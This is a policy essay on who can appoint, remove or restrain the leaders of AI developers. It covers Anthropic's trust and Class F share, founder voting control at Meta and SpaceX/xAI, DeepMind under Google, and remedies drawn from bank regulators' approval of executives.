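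The trust has even less direct power over the models. According to the registration statement, the trustees give advice and have the power to appoint directors, but they do not manage the company's daily business or set its strategy. The company's safety policy appears to give them a similarly limited part. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the listing, says the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Such a review could give the trustees evidence that did not come from management to use when deciding whether to keep a director. But it does not give them a veto over releases like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has, and by the time the trust had replaced enough directors to stop a release, the model might already be on sale.

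Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Under the default rules for Delaware companies, a two-member committee can act only if both members agree. Narasimhan has run a company whose products need regulatory approval before sale, which is useful experience for judging evidence about safety. But neither man has made his career in AI research, so they will depend on others to explain a model's test results.

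The board could strengthen this committee by requiring its approval before anyone appoints, dismisses or reassigns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Jared Kaplan, who took that job in 2024, is less vulnerable to removal than most safety officers because he is one of the seven founders who direct the Class F share. A successor from outside that group would not have this protection. The trust's four directors have enough votes to adopt the rule if they all agree, and they could do so without confronting the chief executive over any particular person.

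### The case for the design and the case against it

In June 2026, before Anthropic had published its plans, the main worry was that investors would have too much power. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, attributes this criticism to Harvard Law. The Class F share addresses much of this criticism, because the public cannot outvote the founders on general matters, however many shares it buys, and has no vote on the trust's four directors.

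The process for appointing and removing directors gives more power to the founders, who also run the company. Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its registration statement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have remained united since, so investors know whom they are trusting. The company is at least honest about the structure's purpose, warning that its leaders may make decisions that reduce the value of investors' shares.

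That argument is hard to reconcile with the one Anthropic made in 2023, when it said that directors needed to answer to disinterested people because good intentions and legal permission to consider the public were not enough. If so, the same applies to the founders, each of whom held shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Their pledge to give most of that money away weakens the financial motive, but they may also want to win the competition to build the most capable models, or believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Their unity also has a drawback, because a group of seven whose members often disagreed would be a better check on the chief executive than one that has stayed close for over five years.

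Another criticism, made by Mowshowitz, is that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office in October 2026 have strong records in health, defence policy, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Christiano, a former trustee, was known mainly for such work, but he now helps to oversee one of Anthropic's main competitors.

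Supporters could reply that choosing directors is a different skill from testing models. Bernanke has led an institution that had to make unpopular decisions, and Stubbs is used to giving the government technical advice. Trustees can also ask the company for resources, which might pay for experts. This argument is reasonable for most appointments, but weaker if the disagreement is about whether a model is dangerous. Trustees who cannot judge the evidence themselves will struggle to tell a director who is rightly cautious from one who is wrong, and may end up trusting the executives they are supposed to hold to account.

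Critics also note that the trust has had no publicly known conflict with Anthropic's management. This is weak evidence either way. The trustees and the founders may agree on most things, since the company's board chose the first trustees and those trustees chose the rest. Trustees may also have privately ruled out unsuitable directors. The trust has had a board majority only since April 2026.

Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the trust, call it a modest experiment that tries to combine commitment with flexibility. Few people would have invested in a company that gave most of its board seats to strangers if shareholders couldn't correct a serious mistake. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example", which was fair because nobody had tried such an arrangement before. But other people need to be able to examine an experiment's results, and at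 present outsiders can see whom the trust appoints but not whom it considered, what advice it gave or whether the company followed that advice.

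## What restrains the leaders of founder-controlled developers and subsidiaries?

Mark Zuckerberg can elect every director of Meta, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Google DeepMind's founders don't have this power because they sold their company to Google. No founder of Anthropic can elect a director alone.

### Meta

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which give him about 61% of the votes, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate responsibility.

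Attendance at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 confirms this figure. Meta (2026) reported that holders of about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part, in person or by proxy, and together had 92.19% of all votes. The Class B shares carried 3,423 million of the 5,181 million votes at the meeting, and about 61% of the 5,620 million votes that exist. If every Class A share at the meeting had opposed Zuckerberg, he would still have won by 66% to 34%.

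Class B shares make up only about 13.5% of Meta's shares, but each carries ten votes, so Zuckerberg needs to hold just over 9.1% of all shares as Class B to keep his majority. He could therefore sell about a third of his Class B shares, assuming that they become one-vote shares when he sells them. If he sold none, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares to end his majority, nearly half its current total number of shares.

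Eleven of the twelve people nominated to Meta's board in 2026 were independent, meaning that they had no disqualifying ties to the company, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg's votes still decided whether they were elected. Wang and Binnie (2026) report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that boards of founder-led companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even when the founder has most of the votes. If Meta follows this pattern, its directors could dismiss Zuckerberg without warning, as OpenAI's board did to Sam Altman. But Meta's directors serve one-year terms, so he could replace them all at the next annual meeting and return as chief executive.

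Some shareholders have asked Meta to give every share one vote. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* contains a version of the resolution that suggests phasing out the extra votes over seven years. Meta's board opposed a proposal on the subject in 2026, arguing that the present structure lets it focus on the long term. It also opposed publishing separate voting results for each class. Separate results would show how often Zuckerberg overrules most of the other shareholders, though they would not change who wins.

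### SpaceX and xAI

At SpaceX, holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. They vote together with holders of the one-vote Class A shares on the other three. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published nine days before its shares began trading, SpaceX calculated that Musk would have 91.6% of the Class B shares and 82.4% of all votes. He can therefore choose all eight directors.

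Elon Musk's 5.219 billion Class B shares and 849 million Class A shares give him 82% of the votes at SpaceX (53.04 billion of 64.337 billion). He can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. He will earn a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and sets up a colony of at least a million people on Mars, and the rest depend partly on building data centres in space. Without these unearned shares, he would still have 78% of the votes.

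An official notice in August put his stake at 48.4% of the shares and over 82% of the votes, according to Trend's *Pflichtmitteilung*. Estimates of about 42% probably leave out shares he has not earned.

Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B shares, voting separately, can remove Musk as a director, chair or chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that this was "not common", because controlling shareholders usually rely on their power to replace the board. Meta's directors could at least dismiss the founder and make him respond, but SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk without his own votes. Class B holders can also act in writing without a meeting or prior notice, so Musk could remove the five Class B directors by signing a document.

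The clause would protect Musk even if he sold most of his shares. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, and a Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. If the other holders kept theirs, Musk could sell all his Class A shares and about 90% of his Class B shares and still own a majority of the Class B shares. He would then own about 3.6% of the company and have 22% of all votes, but nobody could dismiss him, and he would still elect five of the eight directors.

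| | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's share of all votes | About 61% | 82.4% at listing |
| Directors he can elect | All | All |
| Who can dismiss him as chief executive | Normally the board, which he elects | A majority of Class B shares, of which he has 91.6% |
| Smallest stake that keeps his control | Just over 9.1% of all shares | About 3.6% of all shares |

Selling new Class A shares would not weaken the clause, because those shares carry no vote on Musk's removal. The clause also has no fixed expiry date. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, objected that the Class B holders would elect most of the board for as long as any Class B share existed. Musk can also pass Class B shares to family members and certain trusts without losing the extra votes, so his heirs might choose the directors who appoint his successor.

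According to Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control*, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the Californian pension fund CalPERS asked SpaceX to remove the protection. Large investors had some bargaining power before the listing, when SpaceX wanted their money. But SpaceX kept the protection, and its shares sold in what was then a record offering.

### When the developer is a subsidiary

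A parent company that owns all of a developer's shares can normally appoint and remove the developer's directors. SpaceX owns all of xAI, so a separate board for xAI would not restrain Musk unless SpaceX gave up some of its rights as owner. SpaceX planned two board committees when it listed, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. It left its executives mainly responsible for assessing and managing risks, with the board supervising them.

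After Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of both.

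Like the Bancroft family after it sold The Wall Street Journal, DeepMind's founders had already given up their best bargaining position, and their main remaining threat was to leave. Google may well listen to Hassabis because he would be hard to replace, but that doesn't give anyone outside Google a say in who succeeds him. Google's parent, Alphabet, also has shares with unequal votes (Fortune, 2026), so ordinary shareholders have limited influence over the people who appoint DeepMind's leader.

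### Governance in twelve safety frameworks

Published safety policies contain little about who could overrule these leaders. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve developers and scored each on risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. They scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

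| Developer | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind all scored below the median of 20% for governance, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which have outside bodies that elect directors, scored near the top. This is weak evidence that founder control leads to poor governance, because the sample is small and founders who worry about safety may both write better policies and create outside bodies. The scoring also involved judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy.

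A developer that combined the best practices found in the twelve policies would have scored 75% for governance. Most of these practices would not require a founder to give up any votes. Zuckerberg could, for example, require a board committee's approval to dismiss Meta's head of AI safety, though he could still replace the committee's members.

Some of the companies have changed since they were scored. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Meta's board created a risk and strategy committee in 2025 to oversee "core strategic business risks and opportunities". Those risks could include the dangers of Meta's AI models, but the committee's description does not mention them. A policy also restrains a company only if the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although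 xAI's policy had promised to share such results.

It is hard to find reliable evidence about who controls appointments at Chinese developers or whether the state holds a special share in them. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published safety frameworks or signed the commitments to publish them that other developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had signed the commitments but had not published frameworks. The state may have influence over these companies that no company document describes, so we cannot conclude that nobody can overrule their leaders.

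### The case for founder control

The usual arguments for unequal voting rights are that they protect founders from impatient investors and hostile buyers, and these arguments could apply to safety too. Delaying a model for six months may lose customers and upset shareholders, but Zuckerberg and Musk can do it without risking their jobs. A buyer who wanted to abandon Meta's safeguards could not get control of the company without Zuckerberg's agreement.

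There is some evidence that investors do well under such founders. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies listed in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, shares in companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while shares in those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may accept unequal votes only from the most promising companies, which might have done just as well with equal votes. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

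The main objection to founder control is that nobody inside the company can refuse the founder, who can replace any director who tries. Safety then depends heavily on one person's judgement. This may make the company safer if the founder is more cautious than the investors, but it leaves nobody inside able to slow down a founder who is in a hurry. Investors who lose confidence in the founder can sell their shares, but the public cannot opt out of the risks.

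### Restraints from outside

Staff can restrain a founder by leaving, which the founder's voting shares can't prevent. But they can also use the threat of leaving to support a leader, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring their chief executive back. And if only the most cautious people leave, those who remain are less likely to object to the founder's decisions.

Lenders and new investors have the most influence over a company that spends more than it earns. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, over twice its adjusted earnings of $8.8 billion, and expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Stock Rockets Nearly 10% as Revenue Soars 161% and Elon*. If SpaceX needs to borrow, lenders could set conditions, though they would probably care more about repayment than about the safety of its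 models.

Customers have less influence when demand is high. SpaceX rents computing power to other AI developers, including Anthropic, which could object to how xAI behaves and switch to another supplier. But Musk said in October that SpaceX could rent out its capacity several times over.

Tesla's shareholders can veto Musk's plan to merge Tesla with SpaceX. Both companies have set up committees to study the merger, and Musk told investors that he was not taking part in the committees' discussions because of his conflict of interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX touts possible Tesla merger after profits soar* (2026). His votes would decide the matter at SpaceX, but he has no extra votes at Tesla, where the merger needs the support of half of all shares, as Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) explains. By rejecting the merger, Tesla's shareholders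 could stop him from gaining more control over Tesla, but they could not remove him from SpaceX.

Courts can punish a company even when nobody can dismiss its founder. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms for children. Over 2,000 other cases were pending, according to a separate filing by ICCR (2026). The penalty equaled about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the other cases, or an order to change its products, may worry the company more.

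SpaceX has made it hard for its shareholders to sue. To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders must own at least 3% of its shares, alone or together. At SpaceX's October market value of about $2.1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $63 billion. Its bylaws also rule out jury trials and allow class actions only if the company agrees. SpaceX acknowledges that a court might refuse to enforce some of these rules. Musk has also changed which state's law applies to his companies. After a Delaware court cancelled his $56 billion pay package at Tesla, he moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas, where SpaceX is also incorporated. Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the package.

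Regulators can force a founder out of a post, which SpaceX's directors cannot do. In 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of misleading investors with posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $20 million and had to step down as Tesla's chair for three years. However, he remained chief executive, and the case did not concern product safety.

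## Why do these checks weaken inside private companies?

A company usually creates its own checks on appointments, so the people who own or run it can often change them. The president, by contrast, cannot abolish the Senate's power to confirm cabinet secretaries, because that power comes from the US Constitution. Few outsiders can sue when a company's check fails, and people with the power to block an appointment may have good reasons not to use it.

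### Who can abolish the check?

People who want to abolish a check within government have to persuade an institution they do not own. Ending the Senate's vote on cabinet secretaries would take a constitutional amendment, which normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Congress can repeal a protection it created by statute, and courts can strike one down, as the Supreme Court did with the FTC commissioners' protection against being fired without cause, 91 years after first upholding it.

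A company's directors and shareholders can rewrite its charter if they have enough votes. Anthropic asked its shareholders for such a change in September 2026, The Information reported. By the time the company went public two months later, its founders controlled most of the votes. The shareholders may have thought this would protect Anthropic's mission, but it shows how quickly a company can redistribute the votes that a check may depend on.

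A company can also change the rules by reincorporating under another state's law, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas, or by merging, which can replace its charter. A trust or foundation that can veto only charter amendments might therefore lose its powers in a merger. OpenAI's agreement with California reduces this risk by also requiring the Foundation's approval for a sale of the company. But the Foundation can still give up its rights, or it could stop defending them, as the independent directors of The Times did with theirs.

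According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's lawyers put the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company under one set of amendment rules. This makes it harder to weaken the trust by changing whichever document is easiest to amend. However, the same rules include the failsafe that lets enough shareholders overrule the trustees.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and think investors had good reason to want one. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then let "mission guardians" decide how much of that profit to give up. They compare this arrangement with Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000 under a merger agreement that created an independent board for the brand. In Fried and Reiter's view, the board's members harmed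 investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

One ice cream company is weak evidence about what will happen at AI companies. An override can be useful for correcting a bad trust, even though it can also weaken a good one. A company could keep the override but make it hard to use by requiring a very large majority or two votes several months apart.

### Who can sue?

Rights provide a weak check if nobody can ask a court to enforce them. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over a public benefit corporation's purpose. At OpenAI, which is unlisted, the threshold is 2% of shares, worth about $15 billion judging by the value of the Foundation's stake in September 2026.

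Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold for such lawsuits to $2 million worth of shares, making them far easier to bring. At the listing price of $83, a group would need about 24,100 shares, which a few wealthy people worried about AI safety could afford.

Winning would be much harder because the directors' duty is loose. There have been very few public lawsuits over a company's purpose. Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, doubt that these laws can hold directors to account. A shareholder might also use the same right to argue that a company was spending too much on safety.

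Donors to a Delaware charity usually cannot sue over a breach of its directors' duties; only its directors and the attorney general can. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, still got a case against it to trial but did not undo its restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more, winning 20 concessions after about a year of negotiation, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis 2026). An attorney general needs no shares to do this, but has many other responsibilities and can decide not to act.

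Anthropic's trust has no comparable public enforcer. Delaware law requires the creator of a purpose trust to name someone who can enforce it, and a court appoints someone if the creator doesn't. Anthropic chose itself and some of its shareholders, who have little reason to object if the trust is slow to act. The trust may already have been slow. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* estimated from Anthropic's fundraising that the trust would be able to elect most of the board by 2025 at the latest, but its appointees did not form a majority until April 2026. However, the trustees may have spent that time looking for good candidates.

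### Can a company bind itself by contract?

A company can also promise in a contract to respect a check. Ben & Jerry's independent board came from a contract, as does the approval right of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Delaware law expressly allows a charter to limit the board's power, so a charter provision is a clearer basis for such a limit than a promise made by the board.

A contract normally binds only the parties to it, and they can agree to change it. The parties to OpenAI's safety contract are the Foundation and the OpenAI PBC, and nine people sit on both boards. If the PBC broke the contract, most of the directors deciding whether the Foundation should sue would also be directors of the PBC. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the Foundation to have such a contract, which makes it harder for the two boards to drop it quietly.

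The other party to a contract may also change, and the people who negotiated the check may not be able to choose the new one. In March 2024, Unilever announced that it would separate its ice cream division into a standalone business. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, describes this as the approaching end of a partnership that had lasted more than two decades and been full of controversy.

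### Why holders of a check hesitate to use it

Company leaders are hard to replace because staff and investors can leave in response. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

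Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it could survive for some time without new investors. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its business partners hold non-voting shares, but a partner that supplies computing power can still have influence over the company.

Checks also weaken because the people who hold them get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Directors need to know what the staff think, as well as having information about safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board was too far from the company's daily work to foresee how employees and Microsoft would react. If so, the board misjudged the consequences of using its power as well as the case for using it.

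The people being checked often help to choose who checks them. Studies of companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, offer some evidence on this. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), discussed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, found that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helped to preserve the foundation's mission. OpenAI's boards, by contrast, overlap. They also found that such companies do well when foundation directors feel like owners of the business. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its managers, but their one-year terms may make it harder for them to feel like owners.

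A group can share assumptions even if nobody chose its members for their loyalty. The NDTV opinion article *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports that former employees found it hard to contradict Anthropic's prevailing view of existential risk when talking to colleagues. Some agreement is normal in a company with a strong mission. It becomes a problem if trustees hear only one view of a dangerous model, or if the founders treat every faster release as serving the mission.

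Finally, companies rarely announce refusals. Voters can see who was responsible if the Senate rejects a nominee, but if Anthropic's trustees privately reject a candidate, the company can pressure them without the public knowing there was a dispute. The rules can also be hard to find. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post, had to rely on a copy of the company's charter obtained from the State of Delaware to establish what majority could change the trust's powers. The trust agreement was not public when the Harvard Law Review chapter appeared.

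### Does the pursuit of profit wear these structures down?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for listed companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments over time. In their model, someone offers to buy a company at a high price and run it in a more profitable but more harmful way. Each shareholder weighs the gain from selling against the harm, but feels responsible for the harm only as far as their own decision affects the outcome.

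Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling and would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm. If their choice has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only $50, so they sell. In general, a shareholder sells if the gain is greater than *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that their choice is decisive and *h* is what they would pay to prevent the harm. A majority owner who cared as much about the harm would refuse, because their choice would decide the outcome, making *p* equal to one.

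Directors who want to keep control may adopt a harmful strategy themselves before a buyer appears. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price, so they may adopt it even without a buyer. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's directors would have had more freedom to refuse.

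Hart and Zingales suggested preventing drift with charter provisions, unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of all three. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the theory to AI companies, shortly after OpenAI's crisis in 2023. He argued that good corporate governance could help for a while, but catastrophic risks require public controls like those governments use for nuclear weapons.

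*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies protected themselves against the wrong people by limiting the power of ordinary shareholders while giving valuable shares to employees and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". These groups want the share price to rise and, unlike most shareholders, can cripple the company by leaving. While Altman was out of his job at OpenAI, investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value their own stakes at zero. In early 2024, after he returned, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

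This gives the staff a clear financial motive for wanting Altman back, but it doesn't show that money was the main reason they supported him. The chapter describes its account as partly speculative. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman, afraid for their jobs or angry that the board had explained so little. If money mattered most, employees with many unsold shares should have been more likely to sign the letter than equally senior colleagues with few. But that comparison might reveal little, because more than 90% of employees signed.

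Evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in October 2026 between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin cited signs of drift, including Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also criticised a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or influence, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

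Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Both men could choose examples that suited them. A fairer test would follow the same kind of decision over time, such as how long Anthropic delays a model after finding a serious problem. If the theory is right, delays should get shorter as competition grows and each week costs more. Longer delays would count against it, particularly if investors objected.

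Even if Anthropic has resisted drift, its trust may not be the reason. Amodei's list, as Mowshowitz reports it, does not mention any decision the trustees made or changed. Founders who care about safety might have made the same choices without a trust. The trust would matter more if they stopped caring, or if someone else took over.

### Could a credible check be good for business?

The opposing view is that a company gains from credible checks. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think safety and commercial success go together. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company whose leaders answer to someone, and businesses may trust its products with sensitive work. If so, leaders have a selfish reason to keep the checks, because weakening them would drive away staff and customers.

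Investors don't seem to care much whether a company's leaders face outside checks. Anthropic raised a record sum in November 2026 with an outside trust electing most of its board. SpaceX had set the previous record five months earlier, although its directors cannot dismiss Musk without his own votes. Both companies were growing quickly, and investors may have bought the shares despite the governance or without thinking about it.

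Customers seem to respond more to a company's products than to who elects its board. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. He blames the quality of its models compared with its rivals' and a problem with how long it kept customers' data.

The argument is more plausible for staff, because there are few top researchers and many of them have strong views about safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it. If safety-minded researchers also start to refuse Anthropic's job offers and cite its governance as a reason, that would support the idea that credibility attracts staff. If Anthropic hires just as easily after giving its founders more votes, the idea would look weaker. Either test would require comparing Anthropic with other developers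 over the same months, because pay and model quality also affect where people work.

A company's interest in profit could both support a check and undermine it. A safety committee that delays a few releases may improve the company's reputation at little cost, but one that halts the company's most profitable model for a year would probably cost far more than the reputation was worth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic, so their experience offers little guidance on how it would respond.

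### Public offices and company posts compared

| | Confirmed head of a US agency | Director of an AI developer | Head of safety at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The Constitution and statutes | Company law, the charter and the bylaws | Usually the chief executive's delegated power |
| Who can abolish the check | Congress, or for principal officers only a constitutional amendment | Directors and shareholders with enough votes, sometimes only with a trust's or foundation's consent | The board, if it has created a check at all |
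| Fallback | An acting official | The old director stays, or the seat is empty | An interim head chosen by management |
| Publicity | Public nomination and vote | The company announces the choice but not whom it rejected | Often limited to company statements and press reports |
| Remedy if someone breaks the rules | People affected by an acting official's decision can challenge it in court | Whoever holds the appointment right can sue, as can some shareholders | Often only the officer's own employment claim |
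| Cost of leaving | The official loses the powers of the office | The director loses a vote on the board | The officer loses the post but can do similar work for a rival |

Perhaps the most important difference is how easily staff can continue their work elsewhere. If the head of the FTC and all its lawyers left for a private firm, they could not take the power to enforce competition law with them. An AI developer's staff can take most of their skills to a rival. The Senate can therefore refuse a nominee without threatening the agency's existence, but a board that dismisses a popular chief executive may threaten the company's.

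### Possible remedies

A company can make a check harder to abolish by requiring the consent of someone outside it. The veto over editors at The Times lasted 41 years, probably in part because removing it required a minister's consent. OpenAI has adopted a weaker version, under which California's attorney general must receive notice of certain changes but cannot veto them. The consent requirement should also cover mergers and moves to another state. If a check is spread over several documents, each should have the same amendment rules, as Anthropic's do.

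The problem of who can sue is easier to fix. Anthropic could give an independent person the right to enforce its trust and enough money to pay for a lawsuit. If that person's only task were to make sure the trustees used their powers, he or she would have a reason to object when they didn't. Public enforcement has been tested more, through the attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI and California's lawsuit of November 2026, which no court has yet decided.

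A developer could make its staff less likely to rebel against a safety decision by giving them more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had serious accidents. Many companies already link executives' pay to environmental or social targets, but research cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found that executives nearly always met them, because of how companies set the targets. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust could set the goals instead. That still wouldn't deal with harms that appear ten years later, long after employees have received their shares.

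The chapter also discusses two unusual kinds of debt proposed by legal scholars. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. "FLY paper" is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If those new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, an employee who had owned 1% would be left with 0.9%. A developer could use the borrowed money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few investors would lend on such terms, so these debts are unlikely to cover much of an $800 billion computing bill.

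A board would be better prepared to dismiss a chief executive if it kept a possible successor in mind, talked to senior staff regularly and collected evidence first. OpenAI's directors did too little of this in 2023. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust could also use their rights to information and resources to employ independent safety experts, though neither has shown publicly that it does.

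Term limits can stop the people who hold a check from growing too close to the company. The Times introduced a nine-year limit for its independent directors in 2019, but their veto ended before anyone could learn much about how the limit worked. A single long term might suit Anthropic's trustees better than one-year terms, because nobody would decide each year whether to keep them. Outside organisations could also nominate some candidates.

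Secrecy is harder to remove, because few good candidates would apply if a company published the names of those it rejected. But a trust or committee could report each year how many candidates it considered, how many it rejected and whether the company ignored its advice. It could also announce any removal of a head of safety, as the Basel Committee recommends for banks' chief risk officers. OpenAI and Anthropic could start publishing such reports without changing their charters.

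## Could a government decide who may run an AI developer?

Governments already approve or refuse the leaders of some private companies, including banks. They can enforce these decisions because the companies need something from them, such as a licence or a contract. In December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law giving an authority this power over AI developers. But in November, President Trump, who had no formal say, had pressed the chip company Nvidia to take back its chief executive, and it did.

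### How regulators approve the leaders of banks

A British bank cannot appoint a chief executive, a chair or a chief risk officer without a regulator's approval. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, share this work. Their fit-and-proper test covers a candidate's honesty, competence and personal finances. The regulators decide whether the bank's candidate is good enough without considering whether someone else would be better.

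A regulator that applies a fixed standard should refuse an unsuitable candidate no matter who would do the job otherwise, unlike the committee in the earlier worked example, which compared each nominee with the fallback. The regulator might still be less strict with a bank that urgently needs a leader.

The FCA approves most candidates for senior manager roles. Its *Theme 1* statistics, which cover all kinds of financial firms, show that 6,252 of 6,780 applications (92%) succeeded. Firms withdrew most of the others before the FCA could refuse them. The 2025/26 edition puts withdrawals, apparently of every kind of application, at 389, down from 809 two years earlier. The FCA attributes the fall to clearer guidance and more contact with firms before they apply. No statistic would count a weak candidate whom a firm dropped during that early contact.

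Half of the decisions UK regulators made on senior managers between April and June 2025 took 38 days or less, according to Financial Institutions News (2025). The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes to cut the legal deadline for these decisions from three months to two. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm has traditionally been able to use a stand-in for up to 12 weeks without approval. In July 2025, the regulators proposed letting the stand-in stay longer if the firm had applied for approval within those 12 weeks. This would avoid gaps but let someone run a bank for months before a regulator had decided whether they were suitable.

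In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, 112 of them at the start of 2026. These banks notified the ECB of 1,672 fit-and-proper cases in 2025, according to its annual report on supervision. Two thirds concerned board members who oversee management, and a quarter concerned executives. The average case took 113 days, just under the four-month limit.

The ECB had concerns about the candidate in 41% of its assessments, most often about experience, conflicts of interest or whether the person would have enough time for the job. It usually approved the candidate anyway, and attached requirements or recommendations to about 9% of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 candidates, fewer than 2% of the total, after the ECB raised serious concerns. The ECB's report gives no figure for formal refusals.

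As with Senate votes, a low number of refusals doesn't show whether the veto matters. The ECB's figures are more informative than most because they include the concerns it settled without a refusal. But they don't show how many of those concerns would have led to problems.

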